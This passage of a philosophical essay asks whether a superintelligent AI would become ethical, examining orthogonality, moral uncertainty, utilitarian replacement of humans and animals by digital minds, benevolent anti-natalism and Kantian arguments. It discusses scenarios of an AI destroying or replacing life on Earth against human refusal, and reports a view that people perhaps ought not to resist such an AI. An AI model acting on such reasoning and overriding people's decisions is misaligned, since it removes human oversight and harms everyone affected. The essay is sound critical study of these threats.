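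The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips was never its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. That is true by definition, but it doesn't settle which kind of goal real AIs will have, and one of them might well have the second kind.

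People often seem to change their final goals. Häggström thinks they do so partly because they don't know what their goals are. Dung suggests that people's truly basic goals might be biological drives for things like food and oxygen, which nobody argues themselves out of.

There are exceptions to the rule that an AI will keep its goals. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt preserving ecosystems as its goal. The captor will destroy every paperclip it can find if the maximiser refuses, but will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. On most accounts of rational choice the maximiser should obey, and it would then really care about ecosystems, though no moral argument had persuaded it. Bostrom gives other examples. An agent might make keeping its word a final goal so that others could check this and trust it. Or it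 might already want to become compassionate, and would listen to moral arguments only because of that desire.

The orthogonality thesis also does not depend on Hume's view of motivation. Bostrom argues that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. He adds that a highly intelligent agent might lack those beliefs, or that engineers might build a machine that steered the world towards a goal without having anything like human beliefs or desires.

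As Yudkowsky has long argued, for any mind that accepts a moral argument there could be another that rejects it. But people will build only a tiny fraction of possible minds. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI defend the modest claim that an immoral superintelligence is possible, then reason as if they had shown it is likely.

Dung offers some evidence about likelihood. Developers train most advanced AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as it can. Developers can choose almost any reward, however silly, and the system will become good at getting it. Some systems trained on video games learned to collect points by going round in circles forever. This suggests that becoming skilled doesn't give a system sensible goals, at least in games. Dung leaves open whether every reward could produce the ability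 to solve a wide range of complicated real-world problems. If only some rewards can, a superintelligence could have only some goals.

### Would it see that pleasure is worth pursuing?

The most direct argument for convergence appeals to experience. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a mind that had felt pleasure would see that pleasure is worth having in a way that paperclips are not, and that a fully rational mind would then pursue it. Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is meant to support this. If the man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. An AI should likewise see that it makes no difference whether a pleasure is its own or somebody else's.

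The argument may well work for an AI that can feel pleasure, but only for its own pleasure. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would feel anything, and one that didn't would know pleasure only from others' descriptions. An AI that wanted only its own pleasure would also be a threat to whales, because it could use the planet's matter to give itself more. To care about the whales' pleasure, it would have to accept that the boundary between itself and others is arbitrary, and Parfit's arguments for that have left many intelligent people unconvinced.

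The Tuesday example doesn't show that a more capable AI would be moved by a moral truth either. The man's failing, if he has one, is that he doesn't respond to a good reason. An AI that always responded to good reasons would pursue what is worth pursuing, but nobody has shown that making an AI better at prediction and planning would make it respond to them. Bentham's Bulldog concedes much of this and puts the probability that the orthogonality thesis is true at close to 50 per cent.

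### Would learning its goals make an AI ethical?

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) starts from the difficulty of telling an AI what to want. Even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold any paper because all the paper has been made into clips. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was.

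But it is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. If an AI changes its goal for a reason, that reason looks like a deeper goal it already had, and if it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that the AI could look for coherence, adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together. A person who wants to be happy does something similar when working out what a happy life would be. Coherence is a standard for judging goals, but Petersen thinks it is too formal to be a goal itself.

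He then argues that coherence bears on how an agent treats other people. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a woman named Hortense who is indifferent to what happens to her on future Tuesdays, and who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she might hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. Her present and future selves work against each other, whereas a coherent agent would cooperate with its future selves.

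An AI could copy itself, split, or design a successor, so the line between its future self and its descendant would be blurred. Petersen thinks the line between the AI and the people who designed it is just as blurred. The AI is their successor, so he thinks it should interpret its goal in the light of theirs. If its goal is to make paperclips, for example, its designers wanted paperclips that people could use. The designers' goals are connected in turn to other people's, and an AI that tried to make everybody's goals cohere would, in his view, already be reasoning ethically.

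The step backwards is the weakest. The designers' intentions are good evidence of what they meant by "paperclip", and an AI that was unsure what the word meant should take them into account. But understanding why somebody made you is different from wanting what they wanted. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway.

Petersen recognises that coherence alone is also not enough, citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who tries to cause as much suffering as he can. An AI with a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making one type of clip from one alloy, would have nothing to learn about its goal. Petersen estimates about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. Four years later, *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) still listed how a system could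 learn its final values as an unsolved problem.

Even if the argument worked, it would protect creatures according to their goals. Whales have goals, but it is hard to say what an oak tree's would be.

### Hedging against the chance of moral truth

An AI might act on a moral truth without being convinced of it. If it thought there was some chance that destroying life on Earth would be a terrible wrong, it might spare Earth to be safe. Someone who isn't sure whether fish feel pain may reason the same way and stop eating them, because giving up fish is a small sacrifice and causing great pain would be a serious wrong. This argument from moral uncertainty is separate from the argument that all intelligent minds would converge on the same moral views.

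The argument looks especially good when sparing Earth would take only a small share, C, of the AI's resources. As with a remote reward, q × W must exceed C, where q is the probability that destroying Earth's life would be a grave wrong and W is how bad that would be, measured as a share of the AI's resources. If C is a billionth and q is one in a thousand, W only has to exceed a millionth.

But W has to measure how bad the wrong would be by the AI's own standards. To an AI that wants only to count sand, doing wrong is a loss only if it means counting less sand, so W is otherwise zero. It could be 99 per cent certain that killing everyone was wrong and still have no reason to hedge. The person who gives up fish already wants to avoid doing wrong, but an AI without that desire would treat the question of what is right as irrelevant to its choices.

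So hedging works only for an AI that already cares at least slightly about morality, or for one that is unsure what its goals are. Petersen describes a design, which Bostrom favours, for the second kind of AI. The AI considers many possible goals, estimates the probability that each is the right one, and acts on the weighted average. Suppose it gives a 99 per cent probability to counting sand and 1 per cent to keeping the planet alive, and scores its success at each from 0 to 1. If sparing Earth takes a billionth of its resources, its expected loss on sand is about a billionth of a point. Its expected gain on life is a hundredth of a point, about ten million times as much.

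That result depends on scoring both goals on the same scale. If the AI gave itself a point for every grain of sand and a single point for a living planet, the sand would outweigh the planet. There is no agreed way to compare the stakes across different moral views or possible goals. Still, this seems the most promising form of the argument, because it doesn't require convergence or certainty. It also depends less on persuasion than on whether developers build AIs that are unsure of their goals.

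### If realism is false, does nothing matter?

Some people think an agent should act as if moral realism were true, however unlikely that is. They argue that if realism is false, nothing matters, so the agent can't lose anything by betting on realism. This argument is often called the realist's wager.

Bentham's Bulldog uses the wager to strengthen the case against orthogonality, giving realism an 85 per cent chance of being true and the wager a 50 per cent chance of being sound. That leaves a 7.5 per cent chance that realism is false and the wager fails, from which Bentham's Bulldog mistakenly concludes that realism has a 92.5 per cent chance of being true. A sound wager would affect how an agent unsure about realism should act, but it wouldn't make realism more likely, or make an AI more likely to find moral truths that didn't exist.

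The wager also fails for an agent with goals. If realism is false, nothing matters independently of what anyone wants, but things can still matter to the agent. An AI that wants to count sand would still want to in a world without moral truths, and sparing Earth there would leave it with less sand to count. *Response to nostalgebraist* is written by an anti-realist who cares a great deal about friendship, beauty and the end of suffering, and who would lose something important by betting on a morality that opposed them.

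The wager might persuade an agent that cared only about objective value, because it would have nothing to lose if there were none. But such an AI would already be trying to do what is right, and the only question would be whether it knew what that was.

### The truth might not favour life on Earth

An AI that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might still not spare us. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them. They don't advocate extinction, and add that it might not involve harming anyone. Dung says in a footnote that a moral superintelligence might cause human extinction if that was good, but that people probably ought not to resist it then. That may be right in principle, but people would find it very hard to distinguish an AI that had discovered a duty to remove them from one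 that had made an error or simply wanted the planet.

What the AI protected would depend on which moral truth it found. Häggström gives two examples of measures that don't depend on the AI's goals, and they would lead it to treat the same forest very differently. An AI that wanted to prevent violations of the Ten Commandments would have a reason not to murder the people living there, but little reason to spare the trees once those people had somewhere else to go. An AI that wanted the most pleasure and the least suffering would care about the animals too. But if it decided that most of them suffered more than they enjoyed their lives, it might painlessly kill them, and it might replace even the happy ones with minds that could be happier.

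## Impartial concern for welfare, and the risk that it favours replacement

An AI that aimed to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering would be a utilitarian. Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, no matter whose it is. This view gives a powerful AI a simple reason to care about whales as well as people. It can also give the AI a reason to replace both with beings that would have more welfare, and the two reasons are hard to separate.

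### The point of view of the universe

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, starts with how a sensible person treats their own life. Someone with a toothache may put off seeing the dentist, even though waiting will mean more pain overall. Sidgwick thinks this is a mistake, since a pain matters no less for coming later. He takes a person's good to be the sum of the good in every part of their life, with each part counting equally whenever it comes.

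He then treats the good of the universe as a sum of the same kind, made up of the goods of all sentient beings (those that can feel). No individual's good counts for more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there is special reason to expect more good in one case than in the other. A rational being should therefore aim at good in general as well as its own. Species plays no part in this reasoning, and Sidgwick thinks it would be arbitrary to leave out any pleasure of any sentient being. He admits that comparing human pleasures with those of animals is difficult, but it is just as difficult for anyone else who thinks that animals' pain matters at all.

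Sidgwick concedes that no reasoning will move an egoist who says only that his own happiness is his ultimate aim. The argument works on an egoist who claims that his happiness is good from the universe's point of view, because he then has to explain why other people's happiness isn't. The AI that wants only to count sand is like the first egoist, so the argument wouldn't move it either.

Sidgwick ended his book in despair because reason seemed to support egoism as strongly as benevolence. *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) argues that evolution gives us reason to favour benevolence. Natural selection would make people feel that their own interests come first whether or not that was true, so the feeling is poor evidence for egoism. Natural selection would not favour equal concern for strangers, so people who accept that principle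 have more likely reached it by reasoning.

This argument may prove too much, because natural selection also explains why creatures hate pain. According to *Evolution and impartiality*, anyone who distrusts partiality because it evolved should also distrust the belief that suffering is bad, which utilitarians need. Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, adds that selection favours a mixture of concern for oneself and for one's relatives, so it produces neither pure egoism nor pure benevolence.

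Crisp has nevertheless come to favour benevolence. He imagines visiting one planet where rational beings throw away value for no reason, and another where they are completely unselfish and give no weight to whether a benefit is their own. He doubts the first group's rationality more. This seems right, but the argument would help only with an AI that had reasoned its way to egoism. A goal that training has put into an AI isn't a belief, so nobody can show that it is mistaken.

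### Which living things count

The utilitarian argument should lead a digital mind to give weight to the welfare of humans and other animals. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one is made of cells and the other of silicon. The principle is mainly meant to stop people from treating digital minds as an underclass, but it applies in both directions, so a digital mind couldn't dismiss a whale's pain just because neurons produce it.

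The AI could still doubt that the whale feels pain. Some people think that silicon can't support consciousness, and a digital mind might doubt that biological tissue can, perhaps because the only consciousness it had observed directly was its own. Humans would have a good answer in their own case. Bostrom and Shulman think that a theory of consciousness should help to explain why people have the concept and talk about it. Humans wrote about pain long before there were computers, so they can't have copied the idea from machines, whereas an AI trained on human writing might have copied it from them. If anything, the AI has better evidence that humans are conscious than it could offer them about itself.

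The case for whales and beetles is weaker because they have left no written evidence that they are conscious. Bostrom and Shulman think many animals, including dogs, pigs, monkeys and crows, are more likely than not to be conscious. An AI that was unsure could weight each animal's welfare by the probability that the animal has any. If it thought there was a 60 per cent chance that a crow feels pain, it would give the crow's pain 60 per cent of the weight it would give if it were certain.

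Animals would do much worse if the AI judged consciousness by resemblance to itself. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, defines consciousness as similarity to one's own mind. Its author values animals' experiences only to the extent that they resemble human ones, and reluctantly accepts that this leads to some egotism. A digital mind that adopted the definition might give most weight to other digital minds and hardly any to humans. But a definition that favours minds like one's own is no more impartial than a rule of favouring one's own family.

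Concern for welfare alone gives plants and microbes no value of their own. Sidgwick argues that the bodily processes of living things, apart from any feeling, are only complex movements of particles, neither good nor bad. He applies this to people too, and sees nothing desirable in the mere existence of human organisms, even for eternity. An oak tree would matter only for the sake of the creatures that live in it or enjoy it. If an AI could house and feed them in another way, it would have no reason to keep the oak, unless it thought that living things have some value apart from welfare.

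Microbes might count after all if welfare consists in getting what one wants and wanting is a matter of behaviour. A bacterium that swims towards sugar might then have a little welfare, but so might a thermostat. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that some ways of comparing preferences would give a digital thermostat's preferences as much weight as a complex mind's.

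### Super-beneficiaries

An AI that counts a creature's welfare correctly may still not protect the creature. Sidgwick says in a footnote that if giving resources to B produces more happiness than giving them to A, B should have them, however unequal the result. Between humans this mostly favours the poor, because a coat does more good for someone who doesn't have one. But if B is a digital mind that would always gain more happiness from resources than A, a biological creature, A might end up with nothing.

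Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They prefer it to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from each sacrifice people make for it than those people lose. Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries partly because they would need no houses or food and could copy themselves in moments. Hunger, boredom and habit limit human pleasures, but engineers could design minds without those limits. Evolution may also have made pains stronger than pleasures, because an animal can lose its whole future by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal matters as much. A designed mind might feel pleasures as intense as the worst pain.

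Different theories of welfare give similar results. If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, an engineer could build a mind with preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as wanting there to be at least fourteen stars. If it consists in knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of all of them. Shulman and Bostrom also think it would be a suspicious coincidence if brains of human size happened to be the most efficient at producing welfare.

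Impartial concern for welfare can favour replacing the beings it covers. For Sidgwick, the best population is the one for which the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest. Suppose a million whales live in an ocean and each has a welfare of 10, for a total of 10 million. An AI could use the ocean's matter and energy to run 20 million minds as happy as the whales, for a total of 200 million. If only the total matters, the AI should do so, even though it would kill every whale after giving each one's welfare its proper weight.

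Utilitarians usually have other reasons not to kill. Killing frightens and bereaves the survivors, and they may fight back. But a very powerful AI could kill everyone without warning, leaving nobody to grieve or fight back. The argument therefore protects creatures less as the AI's power over them grows.

Some utilitarians accept that replacement could be good. In *Doing the Most Good*, Singer (2015) writes that replacing humanity with another kind of conscious intelligent life "is not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". He points out that human intelligence was bad for chimpanzees, and says it is debatable whether it was good for the universe. He cares less about whether an AI is friendly to humans than about whether it wants to promote the welfare of every sentient being it meets.

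An AI that reasoned this way would be replaceable too. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could lead people to erase obsolete digital minds frequently and run newer ones on the same hardware. If an AI thinks it is permissible to replace whales, it should accept its own deletion once somebody designs a mind that makes better use of its processors. A strictly utilitarian AI might not object, but an AI that did would have a reason to look for a principle that protects individuals, and it couldn't consistently apply that principle only to itself.

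### One part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the resources of a rich future. Policy A gives everything to humans and policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries. Policy C gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans.

Let R be the total resources, d the welfare that digital minds get from each unit, and h the welfare that humans get from it. If these rates stay constant, the totals are

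B: R × d

C: 0.9999 × R × d + 0.0001 × R × h.

Policy C achieves 0.0001 × R × (d − h) less than policy B. As long as human lives are no worse than nothing, this difference is at most 0.01 per cent of policy B's total.

Most people would consider that a small sacrifice for saving humanity. A strict maximiser would still choose B whenever d was greater than h, since it has no reason to make a sacrifice just because it is small.

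An AI could reach this conclusion without being greedy. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, providing 120 months of life instead of one. Keeping eight billion humans alive would then mean forgoing 960 billion digital minds. If each would be as happy as a human, the AI would see sparing humanity as a huge waste of happiness.

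The calculation assumes that d stays constant. If the trillionth happy mind added less value than the first, humans might eventually be a better use of the last 0.01 per cent. Value could fall in this way if exact copies of a mind add little, but Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. Even if they are wrong, an AI could avoid the problem by giving its digital minds different lives. Humans would then be worth keeping only if they had a kind of welfare that no digital mind could have with as few resources.

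An AI that maximised expected welfare wouldn't keep some humans as a precaution in case digital minds turn out to feel nothing. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* raises the possibility that humanity's successors will have neither positive nor negative moral value, which would make policy B a disaster. But suppose the AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that digital minds aren't conscious. It should then reduce d by only 1 per cent. Policy B would still have higher expected welfare unless humans produce at least 99 per cent as much welfare per unit as conscious digital minds would.

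### Protecting the beings who already exist

The weak point in the case for replacement is the claim that only total welfare matters, which is stronger and much more controversial than the claim that welfare matters. Sidgwick acknowledges that if someone already believes in principles such as justice and truthfulness, his argument shows only that benevolence is one moral principle among several, not that it is supreme. Crisp thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to produce more happiness when everything else is equal, but he allows that rights or special relationships could outweigh it. So an AI can accept that it has a reason to care about whales without accepting that it may replace them.

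Rights against being killed would block the most obvious form of replacement. People already recognise such rights among themselves. Few would say that colonists may kill the inhabitants of thinly populated land so that more people can farm it, even if total happiness would increase. A right held by every sentient being would be impartial and would cover whales.

But a right not to be killed doesn't include a right to the means of life. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a basic income that goes equally to humans and digital minds. As the digital population grew, the payment would fall until it could still run a digital mind but no longer feed a human. Humans who depended on it could then starve without anyone having killed them. To be safe, humans would also need a right to enough land and sunlight, and whales would need a right to the sea.

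Another way to block replacement is to deny that there is any moral reason to create happy beings. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On this person-affecting view, the AI does nothing wrong by not creating super-beneficiaries, but it wrongs existing creatures if it harms them to make room. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version would give people no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. It would also give the AI no moral reason to protect whales not yet conceived, so the AI could let every living whale die of old age and prevent any more from being born.

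The protection also disappears once super-beneficiaries exist, because their welfare then counts too. The AI could be one of them. With more hardware, a digital mind could run faster and live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, so it could benefit from far more resources than a human could.

A milder proposal is to give extra weight to the welfare of beings who already exist. Suppose the AI multiplies it by ten. If new digital minds get 120 times as much welfare from each unit of resources as existing biological beings do, giving the resources to the digital minds still counts for twelve times as much. Any fixed multiplier fails if digital minds are efficient enough, and existing digital minds would receive it too.

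Compromise between moral theories seems more promising. An AI could be unsure whether only the total matters. Suppose it scores each policy from 0 to 1 according to each theory it takes seriously. Utilitarianism gives policy B a score of 1 and policy C a score of 0.9999. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that from an ordinary human perspective C is at least 90 per cent as good as A, because 0.01 per cent of such a rich economy would still be an enormous amount. Suppose this ordinary view gives C a score of 0.9 and gives B, under which humans die, a score of 0. If q is the probability that the ordinary view is right, C has the higher expected score when

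0.9 × q > 0.0001 × (1 − q),

which means that q only has to be greater than about one in 9,000. An AI that was 99.9 per cent sure of utilitarianism should still choose C.

The result depends on the scoring, as it does for an AI that is unsure of its goals. If the AI measured both theories' stakes in happy lives, the digital lives lost under C could outweigh everything humans would lose under B, even if the AI thought utilitarianism was unlikely to be true. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some methods lead to this conclusion, but find it more plausible to reserve something for existing humans. The result also depends on how open-minded the AI is. Crisp thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when equally able colleagues disagree with them, but a superintelligence might not consider any human its equal in ethics.

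Policy C reserves its 0.01 per cent for humans, so whales would depend on human generosity unless the AI reserved a share for them too. Somebody would also have to uphold the bargain after digital minds outnumbered and outpaced everyone it protected. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to do so. They compare this to the support people already give to minorities with expensive needs, in which they include the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also ask whether it is fair to engineer someone's preferences so that they agree.

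### Ending life out of compassion

If most creatures on Earth have bad lives, an impartial AI might end life there without wanting to replace it. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that fully respects human interests and understands ethics better than people do. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise, because evolution has made them deceive themselves and cling to life. It also sees that people consider it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier, and infers that preventing suffering is their deeper value. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence would be best for all future conscious beings on Earth.

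Metzinger offers the scenario as a tool for thinking, not as a prediction. He adds that anti-natalists, who think it is bad to come into existence, generally oppose killing and want people to stop having children instead. An AI that followed them might spare every creature now alive and still end life within a few generations. Since wild animals, unlike people, could not discuss the idea, the AI would have to stop them from breeding.

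Metzinger also considers a happier outcome, in which the AI helps humans change their brains so that their lives become worth living. Even then, he says, wild animals would go on suffering, and probably not even a superintelligence could free them. How many animals reproduce gives this worry some support. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of her young survive to breed. If the others can suffer, most cod may have short, bad lives, though it is far from clear that a newly hatched cod feels anything.

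The claim that suffering predominates may be false, as Metzinger admits. Sidgwick thought that human life on average contains more pleasure than pain, and pointed out that most people treat death as one of the worst evils. Metzinger would attribute this to "existence bias", a built-in urge to go on living whatever life is like. He may be right that this urge is only weak evidence that life is good. But an AI that ignored everything creatures do and say in favour of living would need another way to measure their welfare, and Metzinger doesn't specify one. Sidgwick held that a person is the final judge of how pleasant a feeling is at the time, but can go wrong when comparing it with feelings they only remember. If so, an AI could correct those comparisons but couldn't overrule people about how pleasant their current feelings are.

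It is true that nobody suffers from not existing, but nobody is happy either, so this is a reason to end life only if one already thinks that preventing pain matters and losing future happiness doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom describe less drastic views that also give special weight to suffering, but require only that the future contain more welfare than suffering overall. An AI that held such a view could leave Earth alone and create enough happy minds elsewhere to outweigh the suffering here, though this wouldn't help the animals that were suffering.

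An AI able to stop all sentient animals from breeding could presumably do a great deal to help them instead. It might treat their diseases, or limit births so that fewer young starved. But to remove all serious suffering, it might have to change nature almost beyond recognition.

The AI's actions would also depend on its job. Gloor's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* describes the AI in the scenario as one that people build to help them deliberate about ethics. Such an adviser could explain its conclusion and leave the decision to humans, who would almost certainly reject it. Metzinger expects that they would go to war with any AI that tried to carry it out. A much more powerful AI would win, so people would be safe only if the AI respected their refusal.

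### If every subject is the same subject

Open individualism is the view that every conscious being is the same subject of experience, living a different life. If this is true, an AI that hurts a whale will itself feel the pain, as the whale. An AI that cared only about its own welfare would then have as much reason to protect the whale as to protect its own future. Chakrabarti's *Epistle to the Successor* similarly suggests that the AI's identity may be entangled with ours at some deep level, and that this might make it more benevolent.

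Doubts about the self can make the view seem less strange. Sidgwick asks why, if the self is only a series of feelings, one part of the series should care more about another part than about a different series. Derek Parfit wrote that he had once felt imprisoned in a glass tunnel, but when he stopped believing in a separate self, the walls disappeared and other people seemed closer. Crisp increasingly suspects that there are only moments of consciousness, with no lasting self.

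But these doubts don't show that there is one subject. They weaken the connection between a person and their own future without connecting that person to anyone else. As Crisp notes, an egoist who thinks the self is a series of experiences can still want that series to go well.

Open individualism is difficult to believe. The AI doesn't feel the whale's pain when it happens and won't remember it afterwards, and these are ordinary reasons for saying that the pain is somebody else's. A defender has to say that one subject has both sets of experiences but never has them together, and it is hard to see how this differs from there being two subjects.

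*Morally valuable post-human futures?* finds open individualism too vague and treats identity as a matter of degree. Its author thinks that Mike, a middle-aged Republican farmer in Iowa, is to a small extent the same person as the author, and that Mike's chicken is so to a far smaller extent. This view is easier to believe than open individualism, but it would give an AI less reason to be nice to animals, because the AI would identify most with its own copies, then with other AIs, and very little with chickens.

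Even a small chance that open individualism is true could matter to a self-interested AI, because there are so many other beings. If it gave the view a one-in-a-million chance, it would have reason to give the combined welfare of eight billion humans 8,000 times as much weight as its own. But this argument wouldn't apply to an AI that felt nothing, because it would not be a subject of experience, or to the sand-counting AI, because it wouldn't care what happened to itself.

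Open individualism would not prevent replacement either. If a whale and the happier mind that replaces it are the same subject, it is no longer true that the whale loses and somebody else gains, which is the natural objection to killing it. The exchange would be like giving up a dull afternoon for a better evening, which Sidgwick thought any prudent person should do.

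## Arguments from rational agency: Kant, Korsgaard and Gewirth

An ethics that judges actions by total welfare allows an AI to destroy one being to make a happier one. Immanuel Kant's ethics forbids doing this to rational agents, beings that can act for reasons. Kant and his successors also try to show that an agent has a reason to respect others even if it doesn't care about them. They argue that any agent that acts for reasons already accepts something about itself that commits it to respecting other agents. If they are right, an AI that wanted only to count sand, and harmed people to do it, would be contradicting itself.

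### Kant's two formulas

Kant held that the moral law applies to rational beings as such. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he writes that the command not to lie applies to all rational beings, not only humans. If he is right, the moral law applies to any rational being, whatever it is made of.

One formula of Kant's moral law is to act only on a principle that you could will everyone to follow. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) offers a modern version, using the example of somebody who steals a watch from an open display because they would like a new one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, the thief couldn't expect to get away with it, so the reasons work only if others who have them don't act on them. But a good reason is good for anyone in the same position, so the thief can't consistently think these reasons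 justify the theft.

This works less well against an AI with no rivals. Suppose its principle is to take whatever it wants from beings too weak to stop it. If every agent followed that principle, the strongest agent would still get what it wanted, so the AI, unlike the thief, doesn't depend on others' restraint. Kant also asked whether a rational being could want its principle to be a general law. The AI might not want this if a stronger agent could turn up one day, but an AI sure it would always be the strongest wouldn't have that worry.

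Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on who is stronger. If an AI locks somebody up for certain reasons, that person could conceivably have the same reasons to lock up the AI. Those reasons would justify both acts, so the AI would be endorsing its own imprisonment, which Hooker considers a contradiction. But in a contest such as tennis, a player who is trying to win can know that her opponent has just as good a reason to beat her without deciding to lose or to help him.

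Kant's other formula is to treat humanity, in yourself or anyone else, "never merely as a means to an end". By humanity he means the capacity to choose ends for oneself, so the formula would cover a rational machine too. An AI that destroyed people who were simply in its way wouldn't be using them for anything, so the formula might seem to permit this. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), which turns the formula into rules for artificial agents, avoids this result by taking the formula's core requirement to be that every rational being affected by an action must count as part of the action's goal.

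In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard tries to explain why an agent should accept this formula. She argues that people who reflect on their desires need reasons to act on them. They treat their ends as worth pursuing because the ends matter to them, so they must place some value on themselves as beings who choose. Korsgaard thinks they can't keep this value private, because reasons are essentially shareable. When somebody begs you to stop hurting them, she says, you can't hear the words as mere noise. But an AI could understand the words perfectly and use them only to predict what the speaker will do next.

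### Gewirth's derivation

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to turn this line of thought into a proof in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the proof's main steps. In Gewirth's view, an agent has to reason as follows.

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must have them.
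3. Other agents should therefore not interfere with my freedom and well-being.
4. This amounts to claiming that I have a right to them.
5. The ground of my claim is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent therefore has the same right.

"Good" here means only worth achieving by whatever standard the agent uses, so a burglar regards burglary as good in this sense. Freedom is control over one's own behaviour through informed and unforced choice. Well-being covers the abilities and resources that agents need to succeed, the most basic of which are life, health, food and shelter. Gewirth's conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires agents to act "in accord with the generic rights" of those they affect as well as their own. The generic rights are the rights to freedom and well-being.

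The opening steps suit a goal-directed AI quite well, since even the sand-counter thinks sand worth counting. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, notes that Gewirth's freedom and well-being resemble the instrumental goals that Bostrom expects of almost any AI, such as staying in existence. The fit is imperfect because an AI that wants sand counted may not need to do the counting itself. If a better machine could take over, the AI would lose nothing by shutting down. A human can't hand over their life in this way. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, likewise doubt that strong protections against murder would matter as much to beings that others can copy and restart.

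The sand-counter might claim a right to all the sand on Boracay, which it needs and other agents don't. Bauhn argues in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) that a prudent agent has to identify with the role of an agent in general, and so claims only what all agents need. This is plausible for humans, who change purposes many times in a lifetime and can't tell what they will want in twenty years. An AI whose goal will never change has less reason to identify with that role.

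The claim that the right is based on agency is easier to defend. The argument appears in notes from an ethics course at Pomona College (2021). Suppose I say that I have a right to freedom only because I am an American. Then I would have no such right if I weren't American, although I would still be an agent and would still have to claim it. An AI that based its right on being made of silicon, or on being extremely intelligent, would have the same problem, because it would still need freedom to pursue its goals if it were less intelligent or made of something else. So if an AI has to claim rights at all, it can't easily restrict them to machines.

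### From "I need this" to "you must not interfere"

Most of the controversy is about whether needing something commits an agent to saying that others ought not to take it away. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends this step by supposing that an agent accepts that she must have freedom and well-being but denies that she has a right to them. She then has to deny that others ought not to take them away, which means accepting that others may do so. She therefore has to accept that it is permissible for her not to have them, which contradicts her claim that she must have them.

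The philosopher Martin Golding objected that the two statements don't conflict, because "I must have freedom" describes what Agnes needs, while "others may take it" means that they would do nothing morally wrong by taking it. Gewirth replied that both statements are based on the same standard, Agnes's own requirements as an agent. By that standard she must have her freedom, and nobody may take it.

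This reply restores the contradiction but makes the later steps harder. If the standard is only what Agnes requires, another agent, Brian, has no reason yet to care about it. Gewirth accepts this, comparing Agnes to a slave who claims freedom from a master who might not recognise the claim, and he relies on the last step to make her claim a moral one. In that step, Agnes must admit that Brian can make the same claim about his own freedom. But she can admit that Brian's requirements forbid her to interfere with him and still ask why his requirements should govern what she does, like the tennis player who knows exactly what her opponent needs. A private standard therefore leaves every agent with only a private claim, and if the standard instead binds everyone, Gewirth has to explain why Agnes must accept it when she does not yet care about anyone else.

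Golding also argued that someone with no moral outlook needn't talk about rights at all. Agnes can decline to say that others ought to leave her alone without being committed to saying that they may attack her. Gewirth had raised this objection against himself, and answered that even an amoral agent has to use the word "ought". If Agnes has swallowed poison and wants to live, she thinks she ought to take the antidote. Gewirth infers that she ought to be free to take it, and that others therefore ought not to stop her. The last step has the same gap as before. The tennis player ought to hit the ball to her opponent's weak side, but it doesn't follow that her opponent ought to let her.

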